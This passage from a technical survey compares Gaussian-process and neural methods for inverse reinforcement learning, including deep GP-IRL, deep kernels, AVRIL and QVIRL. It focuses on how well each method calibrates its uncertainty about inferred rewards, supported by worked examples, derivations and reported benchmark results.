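Wulfmeier and colleagues used a tiny neural network for the reward, with two hidden layers of three nodes each, which makes 46 adjustable numbers for nine features if every node has a bias. It clearly beat GPIRL on the binary world, both in training and in transfer, and its learned reward closely matched the true one with 128 demonstrations. On the objectworld, where GPIRL had needed fewer demonstrations than the network, the corresponding pictures use 64. The DGP-IRL example used eight demonstrations, but this can't be compared directly with 128, because neither number is a minimum and the demonstrations and grids may differ in length and size. The deep GP's priors should help when data are scarce because they favour simple maps, while a network relies on its small size and added penalties to keep its maps simple. The network is more flexible. A later version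 of the paper dropped the prepared features and used convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over the grid, to learn the spatial pattern from raw colours. This took more demonstrations, but with enough of them the scores approached those with ideal features.

### What has followed

Neural networks became the usual way to learn nonlinear rewards. According to the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), early methods failed on higher-dimensional problems because they used linear or simple nonlinear rewards, and the network of Wulfmeier and colleagues was among the approaches that overcame this limitation. Their method is still used in robotics. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel from Expert data* (2024) applies a convolutional version to docking a vessel. One block of layers extracts features,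 and another turns those features and the vessel's motion into a map of rewards.

DGP-IRL seems to have had no direct successor that puts a deep GP on an IRL reward. A 2025 review of Bayesian methods by Zhou and colleagues describes the reward in IRL as a single GP with a fitted kernel, which is essentially the 2011 design.

Elsewhere, a simpler combination of depth and GPs has caught on. Deep kernel learning passes the inputs through a neural network and applies an ordinary kernel to the outputs,

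$$k(x,x') = k_{\text{base}}\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the network. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains the standard training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights and the kernel's hyperparameters together to maximise the evidence. The network takes over the role of the feature layer, but it is a fixed function once trained, so there are no latent variables to average over.

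In reinforcement learning, deep kernels have mostly modelled quantities other than rewards. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to predict the next state, so that an agent can seek out the transitions it knows least about. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units feeds into a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. The agent can measure the next state, so the closed-form evidence, or a standard approximation to it, is available.

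A deep kernel inside GPIRL could be trained by gradient, since the chain rule can continue from the kernel into the network. But GPIRL's joint objective favours kernels that make states indistinguishable, and a network can easily do this by mapping every state to the same point. To prevent this, the trace prior would have to constrain thousands of weights instead of a few dozen hyperparameters. A network can also map an unfamiliar state to the same point as a familiar one, where the GP's variance would be close to zero. The closest existing method is probably the one by Bajgar and colleagues, which applies kernels to embeddings of Atari images and handles uncertainty more carefully.

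Most current work on uncertain rewards concerns language models, whose reward models learn from people's choices between two answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) brings several approaches into one framework, in which a reward model predicts upper and lower bounds for each reward and the probability that a person will prefer one answer to another. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses something close to a deep kernel, though it doesn't use the term. It freezes a language model, trains a head of about 512 parameters on top to predict preferences, and then applies a Laplace approximation to the head's parameters. If the head is linear, a Gaussian over its parameters is equivalent to a GP whose kernel is the inner product of the frozen features. Because these features come from the language model's earlier training, preferences don't affect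 which answers count as similar, and the kernel cannot collapse as a jointly trained one can.

Deep GPs have also improved on ordinary prediction tasks, where the outputs are measured. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) compared standard deep GPs and a variant called deep sigma point processes with ensembles of neural networks. The variant often had the best-calibrated uncertainty, including under moderate shifts in the data. Nobody appears to have tried it on a reward inferred from actions.

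## How far can its uncertainty be trusted?

GPIRL returns a single reward function. A user can compute a variance for each state from the fitted kernel, using the formula from GP regression, but Levine and colleagues assume this variance is zero during the fit, and they plan with the mean alone. The variance is also too small, because the formula takes the kernel and the rewards at the inducing points as exactly known.

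### What the variance leaves out

In the earlier two-option example, an expert chose A eight times and B twice. With unrelated options, GPIRL's fitted reward gap was 1.08. If A and B are both inducing points, their GP variances are zero, as if the gap were certain. A Laplace approximation to the posterior, the distribution over rewards given the choices, gives the gap a standard deviation of 0.65. With 80 choices of A and 20 of B, the standard deviation falls to 0.24. The GP variance stays zero because, for a given kernel, it depends only on where the inducing points lie.

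The omitted uncertainty also affects other states. A state one length-scale from A and far from B has a GP variance of 0.63. This leaves out the uncertainty in A's own reward, which has a posterior variance of about 0.60. Through the kernel, 37% of that variance carries over to the state, which adds 0.22 for a total of 0.85.

Uncertainty about the kernel is harder to include. In the same example, a correlation of 0.9 between the options reduced the fitted gap from 1.08 to 0.40, yet the evidence is higher for the uncorrelated kernel by less than a factor of two. GPIRL keeps only one kernel, whereas a full posterior would average over both. The error is worst when the fit gives a relevant feature a weight of zero, as in the flooded corridor, because the variance along that feature also disappears. The deep method of Jin and colleagues has much the same problem because it uses point masses for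 the inducing rewards.

### Cautious policies and better questions

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a posterior over rewards is useful because it allows risk-averse behaviour, which matters in fields such as medicine, and shows where more demonstrations would help.

Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the first use with a small gridworld in which a robot knows every reward except one. The unknown cell lies on a shortcut to the goal, and its reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The one demonstration is consistent with either a good or a bad reward there. Under the posterior mean, the shortcut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the robot takes the shortcut. If the robot plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the robot takes the detour.

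Subtracting a margin from each state is too pessimistic on longer routes, because this treats every reward as bad at once. If a route crosses 25 states with independent standard deviations of 1, its undiscounted total has a standard deviation of 5. A margin of two standard deviations on the total is therefore 10, but subtracting two standard deviations from each state removes 50. A common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over, for example, the worst 10% of reward functions drawn from the posterior. Computing it requires sampling whole reward functions, including the correlations between states, rather than using a separate variance for each state.

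The other use is active learning, in which the learner chooses where the expert should demonstrate next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) has the learner request demonstrations where its prediction of the expert's action is most uncertain. In 200 simulated runs, every version of this rule led to faster learning than random requests did. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses rewards sampled from the posterior to estimate where the learner's policy risks losing the most return, and the learner queries the expert there.

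GPIRL's variance is a poor guide to what to ask the expert next. A system that relied on it would never request another choice between A and B, because their variances are already zero, however little the first ten choices revealed. It would send the expert to states far from the inducing points, even if nothing there affected any decision. Bıyık and colleagues could choose informative questions with a GP because their method approximates the posterior given a person's answers.

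### A distribution over the inducing rewards

Dilkas replaced GPIRL's single vector of inducing rewards with a Gaussian,

$$q(u) = \mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma),$$

and kept the GP's own variance between the inducing points. The result includes both parts of the 0.85 in the example above. The kernel hyperparameters still have single values, so doubt about the kernel remains outside it.

The fit adjusts $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and the kernel to maximise the variational lower bound from sparse GP regression, which is the average log likelihood minus the KL divergence from $q(u)$ to its prior. The KL term has a closed form because both distributions are Gaussian. To see what is hard about the average log likelihood, write out the contribution of one demonstrated step to the log likelihood:

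$$r(s_t) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s_t,a_t)\,V_r(s') - V_r(s_t).$$

The average of $r(s_t)$ is its mean under the GP, but the average of the soft value $V_r$ has no formula because each reward function requires its own solution of the soft Bellman equations.

Dilkas proved that, whenever the derivative exists, one can move it inside this average. That makes gradients available by sampling. For the mean $\mu$, for example,

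$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_q[V_r(s)] = \mathbb{E}_q\left[V_r(s)\,\frac{\partial\log q(u)}{\partial\mu}\right].$$

A program can draw rewards from $q$, solve the soft Bellman equations for each draw and average the expression on the right. It doesn't need the derivative of the solver, because $\mu$ affects only how likely each reward is to be drawn. The proof relies on the bound

$$|V_r(s)| \le \frac{\max_x|r(x)| + \log|\mathcal{A}|}{1-\gamma},$$

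where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. In the three-cell corridor the bound is 21, and the largest soft value was 18.1. The value can grow only in proportion to the largest reward, while a Gaussian gives large rewards rapidly vanishing probability. The averages therefore stay finite, and a standard theorem about limits of integrals permits the exchange.

Dilkas concluded from tiny experiments that the fitted covariances could distinguish clear data from noisy data but did not reflect the amount of data. One experiment had three states and two single-step demonstrations, repeated up to three times. Another had ten states arranged in tightly connected groups.

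That second finding is a serious weakness, because a learner that requests demonstrations needs its uncertainty to fall when they arrive. The small size of the test may partly explain it. In the two-option example with unrelated options, one choice of A reduces the standard deviation of the gap from 1.41 to about 1.18, and three choices reduce it to about 1.00. Sampling noise or a change in the fitted kernel variance could hide a difference that small. Dilkas's plots also show normalised covariances, which may hide a change in overall size. A larger test could separate these explanations.

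### One Q-function for many rewards

Chan and van der Schaar avoided solving the MDP for each sampled reward. In their method, AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), one neural network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, and another outputs a single set of Q-values, which determines the policy. The Q-values imply a reward at every recorded step,

$$\hat r = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

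where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The training objective adds up three terms for each step: the log probability of the expert's action, minus the KL divergence from the reward distribution to its prior, plus $\lambda$ times the log density of $\hat r$ under the reward distribution. The last term keeps the two networks roughly consistent. The method needs no simulator and no model of the environment.

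On intensive-care records, AVRIL's policy matched doctors' ventilator decisions 89.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for behavioural cloning, which copies the doctors' actions directly. With antibiotic decisions included, the figures were 75.4% and 70.0%. These scores test the policy, not the uncertainty in the reward. Chan and van der Schaar illustrate that uncertainty with a gridworld map in which the reward's standard deviation is high mostly where the expert seldom went.

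That pattern looks right, but the size of the variance depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the prior has unit variance and the implied reward equals the mean from the reward network. The terms that involve the variance $\sigma^2$ are then

$$-\tfrac12\sigma^2 + \tfrac12(1-\lambda)\log\sigma^2,$$

and they are largest at $\sigma^2 = 1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$ the variance stays at its prior value, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 it collapses to zero. Repeating the same demonstration doesn't change the answer, because every step adds the same terms again.

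Bajgar and colleagues observed this sensitivity in a 3 by 3 gridworld. In five of the nine states, AVRIL with $\lambda = 0.2$ gave the rewards standard deviations below 0.2, but sampling showed that they should have been between 40 and 64. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 made almost all the variances vanish, and lowering it to 0.1 nearly restored the prior. They also object that AVRIL uses a single Q-function, so it can't provide the uncertainty about the best policy that most query rules need.

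### A Gaussian process on Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues presented their method, Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), at a conference in August 2026. It puts the distribution on the optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from them. This avoids solving the MDP, as Li and Burdick's method also does.

In QVIRL, a neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean for the Q-value, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and an embedding $e$, a list of four numbers in most of the experiments. A squared-exponential kernel $k$ compares embeddings, and the covariance between two Q-values is

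$$\sigma(s,a)\,\sigma(s',a')\,k\big(e(s,a),e(s',a')\big).$$

In continuous state spaces this defines a Gaussian process. On small grids, Bajgar and colleagues use an ordinary multivariate Gaussian.

The covariances matter because demonstrations reveal differences between Q-values much better than their level. Two Q-values may each have a standard deviation of 5, but if their correlation is 0.98, their difference has a standard deviation of only 1. The same is true of the reward,

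$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

If the Q-value and the next state's value each have a standard deviation of 5 and $\gamma=0.9$, the reward has a standard deviation of 1.1 when the two values have a correlation of 0.98, and 6.7 when they are independent.

The maximum in this equation isn't Gaussian, even if every Q-value is. Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. It uses exact formulas for the mean and variance of the larger of two Gaussian variables. With more actions, it takes the larger of the first two, treats the result as Gaussian, compares it with the third, and so on. For two independent standard normal variables, the larger has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. With a third, the approximation gives a mean of 0.848, and the exact value is 0.846.

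Bajgar and colleagues also tested a simpler shortcut, which uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean. For the same two variables, it gives a mean of 0 instead of 0.56, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it overestimates the preceding reward by 0.51. The error disappears when one action is clearly best. They found that the shortcut works well in most cases and recommend it as a starting point for anyone reimplementing the program.

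The likelihood assumes that the expert picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*)$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert picks the best action. A formula approximates the average of this probability over the uncertain Q-values. For example, with two actions and $\beta = 1$, if one action's Q-value is higher by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives that action a probability of 79%. The exact average is 78%, and ignoring the uncertainty would give 88%. Bajgar and colleagues also tried estimating the average by sampling, but this made training unstable.

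Training maximises the log of these averaged probabilities, minus the KL divergence from the implied rewards to a prior on rewards. This objective resembles a lower bound on the log evidence, but it isn't one because it averages before taking the log. The quality of the posterior therefore has to be checked by experiment.

### Checking against sampled posteriors

Bajgar and colleagues did this on 100 random 8 by 8 gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of up to five steps. Their reference was ValueWalk, their slower 2024 method, which samples from the true posterior. They chose the $\lambda$ that gave AVRIL the best match on ten other grids.

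| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

QVIRL's intervals are almost exactly as wide as they should be, while AVRIL's are far too narrow. But good coverage is not enough to judge a method here, because the experiment drew the true rewards from the prior. Ignoring the demonstrations and returning the prior would also cover 90% of the rewards, with an average log density of about −2.52. Even ValueWalk improves on that log density by less than 0.1, since 25 steps give little information about 64 separate rewards. The match with ValueWalk's posterior is more informative, and so are the policies. The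 next table scales returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. "Cautious" policies maximise the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the method's own posterior.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Return over the worst 10% of ValueWalk's samples |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average reward | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average reward | 70.8 | 49.0 |
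| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average reward | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 14.0 |

QVIRL clearly learned something useful, but caution hardly helped it. The bad-case return rose by 0.7, well within the standard errors of about 3 to 4, and the true return fell by 3.9. Bajgar and colleagues take the gap between QVIRL and ValueWalk as a sign that QVIRL approximates the tails of the posterior, which cautious policies depend on, less well than the mean.

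The test also provides little evidence about kernels, even though it is QVIRL's best evidence of calibration. It used a version without a Gaussian process, in which the distribution over Q-values was a multivariate Gaussian. Each cell's reward had an independent prior, so no feature connected one cell to another.

The experts matched the assumed model too, including its value of $\beta$. In a separate test, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL wrong values of $\beta$ and found it better to underestimate the expert's consistency slightly than to overestimate it. With very few demonstrations, underestimating it worked better than using the correct value. The user has to supply $\beta$, and the posterior doesn't account for uncertainty about it.

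### Larger tasks

In continuous spaces, QVIRL computes the KL term on batches of transitions and multiplies it by a user-chosen weight, which affects the width of the posterior. In an exact variational fit, halving the weight has the same effect as counting every demonstration twice. Bajgar and colleagues report that QVIRL is robust to the weighting, but they had no sampled posterior to compare with QVIRL's posterior on these tasks.

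QVIRL was tested on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight measurements of its position and motion, and on a simulated highway with 25 measurements. Every method compared reached the expert's level with 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and three on the highway. QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations, and its results varied less over ten runs. It also gave high probabilities to unseen expert actions after a single demonstration, when the other methods were overfitting.

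On two Atari games, each method learned from the screen image and 20 demonstrations. IQ-Learn is an imitation method that learns one set of Q-values without estimating their uncertainty.

| Method | Pong score | Pong log probability | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
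| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL's scores are close to IQ-Learn's, and its log probabilities for unseen expert actions are by far the best, but still poor. If they are averages per action, which seems the only plausible reading, guessing uniformly among the games' usual six actions would score −1.79. QVIRL therefore plays well but remains overconfident about what the expert will do. These figures are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' description of underestimated variance as an unsolved problem of variational methods for neural networks.

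The active-learning results are more encouraging. On the gridworlds, the learner requested up to 30 five-step demonstrations, each time choosing the starting cell expected to reveal the most about the reward. QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. On Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one full demonstration and then requested ten-step segments. Over ten runs, choosing requests by expected information about the reward clearly beat choosing them at random, as did the risk-based rule from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

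The learner only needs to rank its uncertainties correctly to choose good questions, so it can choose well even when its variances are too large or too small. But the 100 candidate states on Lunar Lander came from expert flights, so the learner could not ask about situations that experts avoid, where demonstrations are scarcest.

### When the kernel no longer uses named features

QVIRL's kernel compares embeddings that the network learns instead of hand-supplied features, so the method can start from raw pixels. Its variances can also depend on what the expert did, and they apply to the Q-values that determine decisions.

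The embeddings, however, do not have named features. A large distance between two of them shows that the model treats their Q-values as nearly unrelated, but not whether this is due to police cars, speed or something else. The ARD prior on rewards for Lunar Lander and the highway still uses named features, so a user could inspect its fitted length-scales, with the same reservations as for GPIRL's weights.

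The network also lacks a safeguard of the GP, whose variance returns to its prior value far from the data. QVIRL's standard deviation is an output of the network, and nothing forces it to rise for an unfamiliar state. Bajgar and colleagues note that the posterior is trained only where there are data, and recommend adding transitions from outside the demonstrations, such as the learner's own attempts. Those transitions need no expert, but they require a simulator, a safe environment or existing recordings.

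Moving to a new environment is also harder, because Q-values depend on the environment, as do the values in Li and Burdick's method. A user could again fit a second GP to the inferred rewards, but that GP would need the rewards' covariances as well as their means to keep the uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues do not test this kind of transfer.
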